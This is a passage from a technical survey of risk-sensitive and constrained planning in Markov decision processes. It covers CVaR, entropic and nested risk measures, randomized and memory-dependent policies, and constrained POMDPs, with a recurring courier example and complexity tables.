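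The counterexample contradicts the optimality theorems of Chow and colleagues (2015) and the optimality of a faster version by Stanko and Macek (2019). Ding and Feinberg made similar claims in 2022 and 2023. Jin and colleagues (2019), among others, built on the 2015 result in a study of motion planning for automated vehicles, and Rigter and colleagues (2021) extended it without proof to models in which the agent is uncertain about the transition probabilities. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the decomposition does work for evaluating a fixed policy.

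A similar claim for entropic value-at-risk, a related measure that weights bad outcomes exponentially, fails even for evaluating a fixed policy. Splitting the risk level is correct for VaR, however, where the planner chooses the split that makes the quantile as high as possible. The problem then again has two maximizations and no opponent.

When solved exactly, the recurrence still gives an upper bound on the best CVaR, so a policy whose true CVaR equals that bound is optimal. The courier's plan is optimal because its true CVaR and the bound are both 12.25. Anyone using a policy from a planner based on this recurrence should recompute the policy's CVaR from the distribution of its totals, or by simulation, and ignore the value the planner reports.

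### What is hard, and for which model

Planning to optimize the CVaR of a total cost is NP-hard. This needs its own proof, because hardness results for VaR or variance don't automatically carry over to a different objective. A direct proof reduces from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of integers can be split into two parts with equal sums. Let t be half the sum of the integers. With probability 1/2, the run ends at once with a cost of t. Otherwise the agent goes through the integers, and for each integer a it either incurs a cost of a or takes a small risk of a disaster that ends the run. The disaster's cost is high, and is set so that the risk adds a/2 to the expected cost.

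The agent minimizes the average cost of the worst half of the runs. This average equals t plus the expected excess over t in the runs that don't end at once, so payments up to t add nothing to it. Until the payments reach t, paying an integer lowers the average by half that integer because it avoids the risk. Beyond t, each extra unit paid adds 1 to the average and saves only 1/2. The agent therefore does best when its payments add up to exactly t, which gives an average of 1.5t up to negligible corrections. For the integers 10, 20 and 30, this is possible with t = 30, and the average is 45. For 10, 20 and 40, no subset adds up to t = 35, so the best achievable average is 55 instead of 52.5.

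The integers can be large, so this result does not contradict the pseudo-polynomial algorithm. The difficulty for other quantities depends on how many different outcomes a run can have.

| Quantity whose CVaR matters | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Total reward or cost over a fixed horizon | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial algorithm |
| Non-negative total cost until a goal | NP-hard; solvable in exponential time |
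| Total of positive and negative whole numbers until a goal | No algorithm known |
| One reward, paid on reaching a final state | Polynomial |
| Long-run average of one reward | Polynomial |
| Several rewards of either of these two kinds, with a CVaR limit on each | NP-hard |

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, prove the results in the last three rows. When a run earns a single reward on reaching a final state, the VaR must be one of the rewards in the model, so the planner solves one linear program for each possible value. Long-run averages reduce to the same problem because, as with VaR, only the part of the model where a run ends up matters. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time when limits on the mean and on VaR are added.

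The problem becomes NP-hard with several rewards because randomizing between two options can give a lower CVaR than either option alone. Suppose the agent can take 5 for certain or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.2 both options have a CVaR of 5, but choosing between them with a fair coin has a CVaR of only 3.75. Requiring a CVaR of at least 5 therefore forces the agent to commit to one option. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use one such requirement for each variable of a 3-SAT formula, to force the agent to make it true or false, and one requirement for each clause. If the number of rewards is fixed, the problem for final states can again be solved in polynomial time.

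*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives one linear program for maximizing the CVaR of the reward at a single step in the long run. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, the program has about 21,000 constraints.

Meggendorfer studies non-negative whole-number costs that add up until the agent reaches a goal. Once a run has cost more than the VaR, it is certainly among the worst, and from then on the agent only needs to minimize its expected remaining cost. The agent therefore needs to track its total cost so far only up to the VaR. But the VaR can be exponentially large in the number of states, and the optimal policy may need exponential memory. If the best CVaR is small, the linear programming method takes polynomial time.

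Meggendorfer's tests fall in this favourable range because the best CVaR for the worst 10% never exceeded 167 steps. On a model of a wireless network protocol with 87,345 states, value iteration for CVaR took about a second, the same as planning for the mean. On a robot grid with 12,796 states, it took 221 seconds, compared with 15 for the mean, and the linear programs took over an hour. Meggendorfer conjectures that the general problem is EXP-complete.

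When costs can be positive or negative, as with energy that the agent can spend and regain, the total has no bound in either direction. Piribauer and Baier (2023) prove in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that deciding whether the best CVaR exceeds a given value is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem. This problem asks whether all terms stay non-negative in a sequence where each term is a fixed linear combination of the preceding few, as in the Fibonacci numbers. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide it, and a method that worked for combinations of just six terms would be a breakthrough in number theory. The Skolem problem, which asks whether some term is zero, reduces to the Positivity problem, so the CVaR question is at least as hard as that too.

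Unlike NP-hardness, this kind of hardness concerns whether an algorithm exists, not how long it takes, and it doesn't prove that none exists. It applies to runs of unlimited length that end at a goal. Fixing the horizon avoids it, as it does for percentile limits on several totals.

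## Risk measures that keep step-by-step planning valid

The methods for CVaR, variance and threshold probabilities all need a record of past rewards in the state. A planner can avoid this record by choosing a time-consistent risk measure instead. *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008) describes time consistency as the requirement that, at any point in a run, the best way to continue should not depend on states that can no longer occur. Two families of objectives meet this requirement. Entropic risk averages an exponential of the total reward, and nested risk measures apply a risk measure afresh at every step.

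### Entropic risk

For a total reward W and a degree of risk aversion η > 0, the entropic risk is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\eta(W)=-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-\eta W}\big].$$

The entropic risk measure of a random total W is the certain amount that an agent with exponential utility and risk aversion η finds as good as W. At η = 0.05, a run whose total is 20 lower than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight. As η falls to 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as η grows, it approaches the worst possible total.

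Howard and Matheson introduced the objective in 1972 in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. It allows backward induction because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the agent earns r now and W′ later, then

$$e^{-\eta(r+W')}=e^{-\eta r}\,e^{-\eta W'}.$$

Past rewards therefore multiply the score of every possible continuation by the same positive number, which can't change the best choice. If U_n(s) is the smallest achievable expectation of the exponential with n steps to go, then

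$$U_n(s)=\min_a\ e^{-\eta r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U_{n-1}(s'),\qquad U_0(s)=1,$$

and the entropic risk is −ln U_n(s)/η. If the reward depends on the outcome, as the courier's does, its factor moves inside the sum. The work is again of order H·S²·A. In practice the planner should store logarithms, since a factor such as e^−1000 is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers.

A slow trip is worth 6 to the courier, while a fast trip is worth 6.83 at η = 0.05 and only 5.06 at η = 0.1. The courier goes fast on both trips if η is below about 0.075 and slowly on both if it is higher. An accident on the first trip does not affect the second, so a crash never makes this courier speed up.

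For small η, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the approximation

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\eta(W)\approx\mathbb E[W]-\frac\eta2\,\mathrm{Var}(W).$$

A fast trip has mean 8 and variance 36, so the approximation gives 7.1 at η = 0.05 and 6.2 at η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, a courier using the approximation would wrongly choose the fast trip. The approximation drops terms that penalize rare large losses. Those terms matter once η times the size of a loss is no longer small, and here that product is 2.

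Entropic risk can also be read as a worst case. An imaginary opponent changes the probabilities of the runs to make the average plus a penalty as low as possible. The penalty is 1/η times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the true ones. At η = 0.05, the opponent raises the accident probability of a fast trip from 0.1 to 0.23. This lowers the average from 8 to 5.36, and adding the penalty of 1.47 gives 6.83 again. Relative entropy adds up over the steps of a run, so the opponent can decide each step separately. Under CVaR the opponent can't, because a single cap limits the changes over the whole run.

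### What is hard about the exact value

*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) analyses the complexity of optimizing entropic risk for non-negative rewards summed without discounting, in both MDPs and games with an opponent. The paper reduces this to a problem of reaching a target, in which each reward r ends the run early with probability 1 − e^(−ηr) and the planner minimizes the probability of surviving until no more reward can be earned. A stationary deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

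These probabilities are usually irrational. This makes planning difficult because an algorithm must compare such numbers exactly to decide whether the best value reaches a threshold. For example, if a run earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, η = 1, and the definition uses powers of 2 instead of e, the entropic risk is 2 − log₂ 3.

| Question for an MDP | Known upper bound |
|---|---|
| Threshold, with powers of e | EXP, for rational inputs and a fixed algebraic η |
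| Threshold, with powers of a rational number | PSPACE |
| The same, with small rewards, η and threshold | Polynomial |
| Best value to within ε | Polynomial in the model size and log(1/ε), if η times each non-zero reward is neither very large nor very small |

Baier and colleagues had to assume Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials, to settle the first row. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2025), in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, removed that assumption. None of these bounds proves that the problem is hard, and it is not known whether a faster exact method exists for rational inputs. The obstacle appears even when the planner evaluates one fixed policy. The last row is the relevant one for most users, because a difference in the thirtieth decimal place doesn't matter to them.

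*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) extends the stationary result to rewards of either sign, provided that the process eventually ends under every policy. The value can still be minus infinity. Suppose waiting costs 1 per step and the wait ends with probability 0.1 at each step. The expected cost is 10, but for any η above about 0.105, the product of the weight e^η and the survival probability 0.9 exceeds 1, so the sum diverges. If computed values diverge, it makes sense to try a lower η before looking for a bug.

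### Why discounting brings back the clock

With a discount factor γ, the rewards from step t onwards are multiplied by γ^t in the total. The exponent then contains ηγ^t instead of η, so the agent acts as if its risk aversion shrank over time. Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies for this objective need not be stationary.

Suppose the courier makes an endless series of trips with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. It goes slowly on roughly the first 28 trips and fast on all later ones, although the trips are identical. If it re-plans on trip 40 as though it were the first, it goes slowly again. The agent must therefore remember the step number, which is far easier than remembering a running total.

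*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that plans with these time-dependent levels and comes within a chosen error of the optimum. The agent is almost risk-neutral late in the run, so the planner needs the changing levels for only a limited number of steps. Entropic risk differs from the mean by at most η/8 times the squared range of the total reward. With rewards between −10 and 10 and the values above, the planner can use the changing levels for 653 steps and then maximize the mean, losing at most 0.1.

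Discounting by γ often only represents the chance that the process stops. Discounting and random stopping are interchangeable for expected reward, but Su and colleagues show that they can lead to very different policies under risk aversion. In that case, modeling the stopping explicitly is better, and it also makes the optimal policy stationary again.

### Entropic value-at-risk

The parameter η is hard to choose and depends on the unit of account. An η of 0.05 per euro is 0.0005 per cent, and a planner who forgets the conversion gets an almost purely worst-case policy. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces η by a fraction α, as in CVaR:

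$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(W)=\sup_{\eta>0}\Big[\mathrm{ERM}_\eta(W)+\frac{\ln\alpha}{\eta}\Big].$$

EVaR never exceeds the CVaR at the same α, so a policy with an EVaR of 600 has a CVaR of at least 600. *RASR* (2022) proves that any EVaR-optimal policy is also optimal for entropic risk at some η. The planner can therefore solve the entropic problem over a grid of η values and keep the best result, and Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give a grid for which this takes polynomial time.

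The bound can be loose. Under EVaR, the two-trip courier should go slowly unless α exceeds about 0.915, whereas under CVaR two fast trips are better from 0.55 upwards. The bound becomes much tighter when many independent risks add up.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies the same idea to threshold probabilities, using the inequality P[W ≤ v] ≤ e^(ηv) E[e^(−ηW)]. With η at about 0.04, the inequality gives a hundred fast trips at most a 1.2% chance of ending at 600 or less. The true probability is 0.2%.

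### Nested risk measures

Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, keeps ordinary backward induction and replaces the average over next states by a one-step risk measure ρ:

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\rho_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big(V_{n-1}(s')\big)\Big].$$

With CVaR as ρ, the planner sorts the next states by value and averages the worst fraction α. This takes little more computation than the mean, and for a fixed horizon the exact answer takes polynomial time. With discounting, each sweep of value iteration shrinks the error by a factor of γ as usual, and a stationary deterministic policy is optimal. For a fixed γ, value iteration therefore reaches any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. If γ may be arbitrarily close to 1, the exact problem resembles a general game against an opponent, for which nobody knows a polynomial algorithm.

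The opponent here is nature, which can multiply any transition probability by up to 1/α at each step, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. Over H steps, these factors can multiply to 1/α^H. Under the CVaR of the total, the probability of a whole run can increase by a factor of at most 1/α.

For the courier, with 20 subtracted per accident and α = 0.48, the two measures compare as follows.

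| Plan | CVaR of the total | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 12 | 12 |
| One slow, one fast | 11.83 | 11.83 |
| Fast, then fast only after an accident | 12.25 | 11.80 |
| Fast, then fast only if the first trip went well | 11.25 | 11.70 |
| Fast, fast | 11.67 | 11.67 |

The nested planner compares 6 with 5.83 on each trip, so it chooses the slow trip both times. It earns a mean of 12, compared with 14.2 for the plan with the best CVaR of the total.

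The fourth plan shows that nesting isn't always more cautious. After a safe first trip, the opponent for the total has saved some of its allowance and can raise the accident probability further than the nested opponent can. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian prove in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that repeating a measure at each step can overstate or understate the risk of the total. Deciding in general whether one measure always dominates the other is NP-hard. A good nested CVaR therefore doesn't guarantee a good CVaR of the total, but a good EVaR does.

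Over longer runs the gap can become enormous. For a courier that makes a hundred fast trips, with a mean total of 800, the values are:

| Fraction α | CVaR of the total | EVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 751 | 724 | 583 |
| 10% | 690 | 660 | −1,000 |

A hundred slow trips earn 600 under every measure. CVaR and EVaR both value the fast plan above 600 and choose it, while nested CVaR rejects it. At the 10% level, the worst tenth of outcomes on each trip is the accident, so nested CVaR values the fast plan at the total from a run with an accident on all hundred trips. Such a run has probability 10^−100.

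The nested value also depends on how the model divides up time. Suppose α = 0.5 and there is a loss of 100 with probability 1/4. If a single step determines the outcome, the value is −50. Now suppose two fair coin flips determine it instead. If the first lands heads, there is no loss, and if it lands tails, the second decides whether the loss occurs. The total loss has the same distribution, but the value falls to −100. Switching from hourly to one-minute steps can therefore make the agent more cautious even when the risk is unchanged.

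Without discounting, the value can also be minus infinity. In the waiting example, this happens whenever α is 0.9 or less, because the worst-case transition probabilities then keep the agent waiting forever.

### When each family is a fair substitute

Su and colleagues note that entropic risk is the only measure with the tower property among those that depend only on the distribution of the total. This property means that applying the measure to the values of a run's possible continuations gives the value of the whole run. The mean and the worst case are limiting cases of entropic risk. A planner who wants a tail average of the total therefore has to keep a record of the run so far, accept an approximation such as EVaR, or use a measure that no longer describes the risk of the total.

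Entropic risk suits long runs of moderate, roughly independent gains and losses. The user can set η by finding one gamble they consider just as good as a guaranteed amount. A courier who is indifferent between the two speeds has η ≈ 0.075. But a fixed η ignores the horizon, so a courier with η = 0.1 drives slowly a hundred times in a row, although the fast plan would almost certainly earn more. If the requirement concerns the whole run, EVaR is better because it adjusts η to the run's length. Neither fits a hard budget, because an agent whose choices ignore past rewards doesn't become more careful as the budget runs out.

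A nested measure is appropriate when the transition probabilities are doubtful and could be wrong in the same direction at every step. It also suits a system whose operators re-plan midway and must reach the same decisions from the current state alone. It is a poor way to express "the worst 10% of runs". Anyone using it for that should choose a one-step α much closer to 1 and check the CVaR of the total by simulation. For a hundred fast trips, a one-step level of 0.80 reproduces the CVaR of the total at 0.48, but a different plan or horizon would need a different level.

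## How much randomness and memory the policy needs

Several kinds of policy can often meet the same requirement, and the simplest to run and inspect is rarely the one that earns most. With at most 0.15 expected accidents over two trips, the courier can choose between these:

| Kind of policy | Best plan | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, fixed in advance | One slow trip, one fast | 16 |
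| Deterministic, reacts to the first trip | Fast, then fast only after an accident | 16.4 |
| Randomized, ignores the first trip | Fast, then a coin flip | 18 |
| Randomized, reacts to the first trip | The same | 18 |

Memory helps the deterministic courier a little but doesn't help the randomized one. Giving up randomness reduces the courier's pay by about a tenth, but the loss depends on how much of the budget each decision uses. With a hundred trips and a budget of 7.55 expected accidents, a plan fixed in advance can include 75 fast trips and earn 900, while the best randomized plan earns 902. If an agent has a single action that earns 100 and uses 100 units of its budget, and the budget is 99, a deterministic agent earns 0 and a randomized one earns 99 on average.

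### One draw per step or one draw per run

An agent can randomize each time it acts, or it can pick a complete deterministic plan at random at the start and follow it. Each method can reproduce the other by Kuhn's theorem, which Main and Randour (2025) recall in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*. For example, the courier can flip its coin before the first trip instead of after it, and then follow either "fast, fast" or "fast, slow".

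Exactly reproducing a policy that flips a coin at every step of an endless run may need a random draw from uncountably many deterministic plans. Far fewer are enough if only expected values have to match. Main and Randour prove that a draw among at most d + 1 deterministic plans can achieve any combination of d expected values that some policy achieves, provided that these values are finite under every policy. With M budgets there are M + 1 expected values, one for the reward and one for each cost, so the theorem gives a bound of M + 2 plans. The best policy lies on the boundary of the achievable set, which reduces the bound to M + 1.

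Their example is a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units in more than 90% of cases and to keep the average journey shorter than 27. No deterministic plan meets both requirements, but a random choice between "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

With a budget of 0.15, the courier can also choose "fast, fast" with probability 3/4 and "slow, slow" otherwise. This gives the same expected pay and accidents as the coin-flip plan, but two accidents happen in 0.75% of runs instead of 0.5%. So if the requirement concerns the variance or the CVaR, the planner has to evaluate the specific mixture it uses.

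The two methods differ much more when one draw lasts for many runs. Suppose a company installs 1,000 robots that each work 300 days a year. If each robot draws its plan every morning, each has an expected 45 accidents a year, which meets the limit. If each draws only once, at installation, about 750 robots always drive fast and have an expected 60 accidents a year each, while the others have none. The fleet still meets the limit on average, but the fast robots exceed it for as long as they are in service.

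Iterative algorithms can create the same problem. Methods that alternate between updating the policy and the Lagrange multiplier usually come with a guarantee for a policy drawn at random from all the intermediate ones. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the user must store every intermediate policy and that any one of them may violate the limits significantly. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that means storing 100 million probabilities.

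The method in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) returns a single randomized policy. It adds τ times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The best policy for each multiplier is then unique, which removes the ties that the courier faces at a penalty of 40 per accident. With τ = 0.1 and a penalty of about 38.9, the courier goes fast with probability 0.75 on each trip and meets the budget exactly. The number of policy updates grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the allowed error in both reward and constraints. The paper notes that tightening the constraint slightly can remove the remaining violation from the final policy.

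### A clock in place of a random draw

A deterministic agent can use something else that varies in place of random choices. The courier that earns 16.4 uses the outcome of the first trip. In a long run, the step number often works just as well.

Suppose the courier makes an endless series of trips with γ = 0.99. Always driving fast leads to 10 discounted expected accidents, and the budget is 7.5.

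| Plan | Discounted pay | Discounted accidents | Accidents expected in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.75 on every trip | 900 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Fast on trips 1–137, fast with probability 0.94 on trip 138, then always slow | 900 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Slow on trips 1–28, fast with probability 0.37 on trip 29, then always fast | 900 | 7.5 | 97.1 |
| Fast on trips 1–137 and trip 145, otherwise slow | 899.997 | 7.4999 | 13.8 |

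Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that plans of the form in the second and third rows are sufficient. If some policy meets all M budgets, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step, the policy may randomize and depend on time, but randomization adds at most M actions in total, and dependence on time also adds at most M. A stationary randomized policy, by contrast, may have to randomize at every step forever.

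This works because the remaining budget, measured from the current step, changes as the agent acts and can eventually equal the cost of a deterministic policy. In the second row, the courier has used up its budget after trip 138 and can then drive slowly for ever at zero cost. In the third row, the unused budget grows relative to the discounted future until it covers driving fast for ever. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) studies how the best randomized policy changes with the budget and uses this to improve Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm.

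The first three plans tie in the linear program, although the third causes seven times as many accidents over 1,000 trips as the second. The planner should break the tie by choosing the plan with the lowest undiscounted number of accidents.

Randomness in the environment can also replace randomness in the policy. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018) show in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* that a deterministic stationary policy can be optimal when no single state ever has positive probability, as when the state includes an exact weight or temperature. The courier could then go fast or slow depending on the fourth decimal place of its load's weight. This policy is formally deterministic, but its choices are effectively random because nobody can predict that digit.

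### Different discount factors for reward and cost

The plans in the table tie because the same discount factor applies to pay and accidents, so a fast trip earns the same amount per accident at any time. If the factors differed, the timing would matter.

If the discount factor is 0.9 for pay and 0.99 for accidents, early fast trips are worth the most. Driving fast on the first 137 trips earns nearly 100, while driving fast with probability 0.75 on every trip earns 90. If the factors are swapped, the best plan postpones accidents. Always driving fast then leads to only 1 discounted accident, and under a budget of 0.75 the courier drives slowly on the first two trips, usually on the third, and fast on every trip after that. The budget hardly restricts the courier, so a planner should be very wary of discounting a cost faster than the reward.

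*Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that optimal policies keep the same general form even when the objective and the constraints are sums of rewards with different discount factors. The policy depends on time and randomizes a little at first, then becomes deterministic and stationary. The paper also gives a linear-programming algorithm for approximate solutions. Feinberg showed that the problem is NP-hard if the policy cannot depend on time.

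### Remembering what has already happened

Some tasks require both randomness and a record of the past. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to reach a goal and must also pass a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. The agent starts in one of two places with equal probability. From the first, it can try for a checkpoint any number of times before going to the goal, with a 0.1 chance of success each time. From the second, it can reach either the goal or a checkpoint, but not both.

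The best policy tries for the checkpoint from the first place until it succeeds, and then goes to the goal. From the second place, it goes to the goal with probability 0.2. Overall it reaches the goal with probability 0.6, while the best deterministic policy reaches it with probability 0.5. An agent without memory can't tell whether it has passed the checkpoint, but it can come close to 0.6 by waiting. If it leaves the first place for the goal with probability 0.001 at each decision, it reaches the goal with probability 0.595, but after about 1,000 decisions on average, compared with about 11 for the agent with memory. No policy without memory is best, because waiting longer is always slightly better, as with the waiting agent of Savas and colleagues.

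Xuan and Wang's general method adds a record of progress on each of the two tasks to the state. The agent follows one policy, which may randomize, until it completes either task, then switches to a deterministic policy for the other. A linear program finds the combined policy. The method requires tasks that can be completed in finitely many steps, such as "visit A, then B". A task such as "keep returning to base forever" is never complete, so the agent would have no point at which to switch.

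A policy can also need randomness to meet percentile limits on several quantities. Randour and colleagues prove this with a three-state example. The agent chooses once between a run that scores 1 on the first quantity and 0 on the second, and a run with the scores reversed. If each quantity must reach 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, the agent has to choose each run with probability 1/2.

The memory required depends on the quantity:

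| Quantity under several percentile limits | Memory that is enough |
|---|---|
| Whether the run reaches each of several target sets | Exponential in the number of sets; linear if they are nested |
| Highest or lowest reward in the run | Linear in the number of limits for one quantity, exponential for several |
| Highest reward that keeps recurring | Constant |
| Long-run average of one quantity | Constant |
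| Long-run averages of several quantities | Infinite |
| Non-negative total cost until a target | Exponential |
| Discounted total, within a tolerance | Exponential |

The exponential bound for target sets can't be improved in general. In the proof, the agent passes through a series of rooms and is sent left or right at random in each. In a second series, it must choose the side opposite the one it was sent to in the corresponding room of the first. With ten rooms in each series, it has to remember ten independent bits, which takes 1,024 memory states. With fewer, it fails with positive probability.

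A policy can need infinite memory because of how the long-run average is defined. Suppose a machine must keep the long-run share of its time on each of two jobs at 1, where the long-run share is the upper limit of the running average. The machine can meet both requirements by working on one job until that job's average is close to 1, then on the other for far longer, and so on in ever-longer phases. A user would probably regard this as neglecting each job in turn. If the lower limit is used instead, meeting the thresholds exactly can still require infinite memory, but finite memory is enough to come within any chosen distance of them.

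### Mixing policies that already exist

A user may have several tested policies and want only the best mixture of them. This is easy if the agent draws one policy at the start of each run. The mixture's expected reward and cost are then weighted averages of the individual policies' expected rewards and costs, so a linear program with one variable per policy finds the best weights.

*Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best weights becomes NP-hard, even approximately, if the agent redraws its policy at every step using fixed weights. In the paper's construction, the agent makes two draws that matter and is penalized if it draws the same policy twice or two policies that conflict. The best weights are spread evenly over the largest group of policies without conflicts, and finding that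 group is NP-hard. For example, if there are three policies and the second conflicts with both others, the agent should draw the first and third with equal probability. It then draws the same policy twice, and is penalized, in half of all runs.

If the agent drew one of these policies at the start, it would always pay. This is consistent with Kuhn's theorem, because drawing at every step also produces plans that switch from the first policy to the third, and the user's list doesn't include those. Banijamali and colleagues suggest combining the policies' occupancy measures instead. Their algorithm runs in time linear in the number of states, and its result is close to the best mixture if the policies visit mostly the same states.

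### What each requirement calls for

The table covers policies that may use any amount of memory and randomness. With a finite horizon, the agent usually also needs to know the step number.

| Requirement | Does randomness help? | What the agent must remember | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward only | No | Nothing | Polynomial |
| Limits on expected cost | Yes, in at most one state per budget | Nothing | Polynomial; NP-hard for deterministic policies |
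| One limit on every run | No | Cost so far | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial |
| Limit on expected future cost after every history | Yes | Its current target | Polynomial within a chosen error, for fixed γ |
| Chance constraint on total cost | Yes | Cost so far | PP-hard or harder; pseudo-polynomial |
| Best threshold probability or value-at-risk | No | Total so far | PP-hard or harder; pseudo-polynomial |
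| Limit on the variance of the total | Yes | Total so far | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial within a chosen error |
| Best CVaR of the total | No | Amount still to earn | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial |
| Limit on the CVaR of the total | Yes | Amount still to earn | NP-hard; pseudo-polynomial |
| Entropic risk | No | Nothing; the step number if discounted | Polynomial within a chosen error, for moderate risk aversion |
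| Nested CVaR | No | Nothing | Polynomial within a chosen error, for fixed γ |

### Running and auditing the policy

The record of past cost takes little memory, but the policy table can be large, with about 100 million entries for 1,000 states, 100 steps and a budget of 1,000 euros. The record must also survive a restart. If the cost limit applies to every run, an agent that has lost its record can assume that it has spent the whole budget and choose actions that cost nothing, if there are any. Threshold, variance and CVaR objectives have no such safe default. For example, the courier that maximizes the average of its worst 48% of runs goes fast when its record shows an accident, so it takes more risk if the record wrongly shows one.

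To reproduce a randomized decision, an investigator needs the random number as well as the state, the memory and the policy version. If the software computes each random number from a secret key, the run number and the step number, the investigator can recompute it later and outsiders can't predict it. Drawing once per run is simpler, because there is only one number to log and the plan to test is deterministic. This is often the best compromise, as long as the agent draws a new number for each run.

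Auditors should ask which policy a guarantee covers. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a guarantee for the policy returned at the end is not interchangeable with one for the sequence of policies tried during learning. Checking whether an agent meets the limit by watching it is slow. A courier that always drives fast has 0.2 expected accidents a day instead of 0.15, and this difference takes about 290 working days to reach two standard errors. Before each robot's first trip, an auditor can calculate its expected number of accidents from the policy and the log of draws.

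## Constraints when the state is only partly observed

All the methods so far assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, give the example of engineers who maintain a bridge. The engineers don't know its exact condition, because they can't see fatigue damage directly and their inspections are imperfect. They want low lifetime costs and a probability of failure of, say, no more than one in a million.

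A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations to the MDP, with probabilities O(o | s′, a) that the agent receives observation o when action a leads to state s′. The agent must choose each action using only its past actions and observations. In a constrained POMDP, the planner looks for a policy of this kind that maximizes expected reward while keeping expected costs within given budgets. A chance-constrained POMDP instead limits the probability of ending up in a set of failure states.

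### Beliefs in place of states

The agent can summarize its history as a belief, a probability b(s) for each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the expected cost of an action is the average Σ b(s) c(s, a) over the hidden states.

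Suppose the courier's road is icy all day with probability 0.4 and dry otherwise, and the courier can't see which. A fast trip causes an accident with probability 0.25 on ice and 0 on a dry road, so the first fast trip has an accident probability of 0.1. After a safe fast trip, the courier's belief in ice falls to (0.4 × 0.75)/0.9 = 1/3, and the next fast trip has an accident probability of 0.083. After an accident, the courier knows the road is icy, and the next fast trip has an accident probability of 0.25. A slow trip doesn't change the courier's belief.

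| Plan | Expected accidents | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 0 | 12 |
| One slow, one fast | 0.1 | 16 |
| Fast, then fast only after an accident | 0.125 | 16.4 |
| Fast, then fast only if the first trip went well | 0.175 | 19.6 |
| Fast, fast | 0.2 | 20 |

With a budget of 0.15 expected accidents, the best deterministic plan speeds up only after an accident, when the courier has just learned that the road is dangerous. The best randomized plan uses the plan in the fourth row with probability 6/7 and the one in the first row otherwise, and it earns 18.51. A courier that could see the ice would earn 19.2, so an ice sensor is worth up to 0.69 a day.

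### What the constraint adds

Planning in POMDPs is hard even without a constraint. It is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon, and *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) points out that it is at least as hard for an infinite one. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) cite a proof that for infinite horizons no algorithm can always decide whether a good enough time-dependent policy exists, for either discounted totals or long-run averages. With discounting, a planner can still come within any chosen error by planning for a large enough finite number of steps, but for long-run averages even approximation is impossible.

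*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) shows that a constraint adds a new difficulty when the horizon is a small constant.

| Horizon | No constraint | Cost limit, randomized policy | Cost limit, deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as three steps | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard, with an FPTAS |
| Grows with the model | PSPACE-complete; no guaranteed fraction of the optimum in polynomial time unless P = NP | At least as hard | At least as hard |
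| Infinite, discounted | Undecidable exactly | At least as hard | At least as hard |

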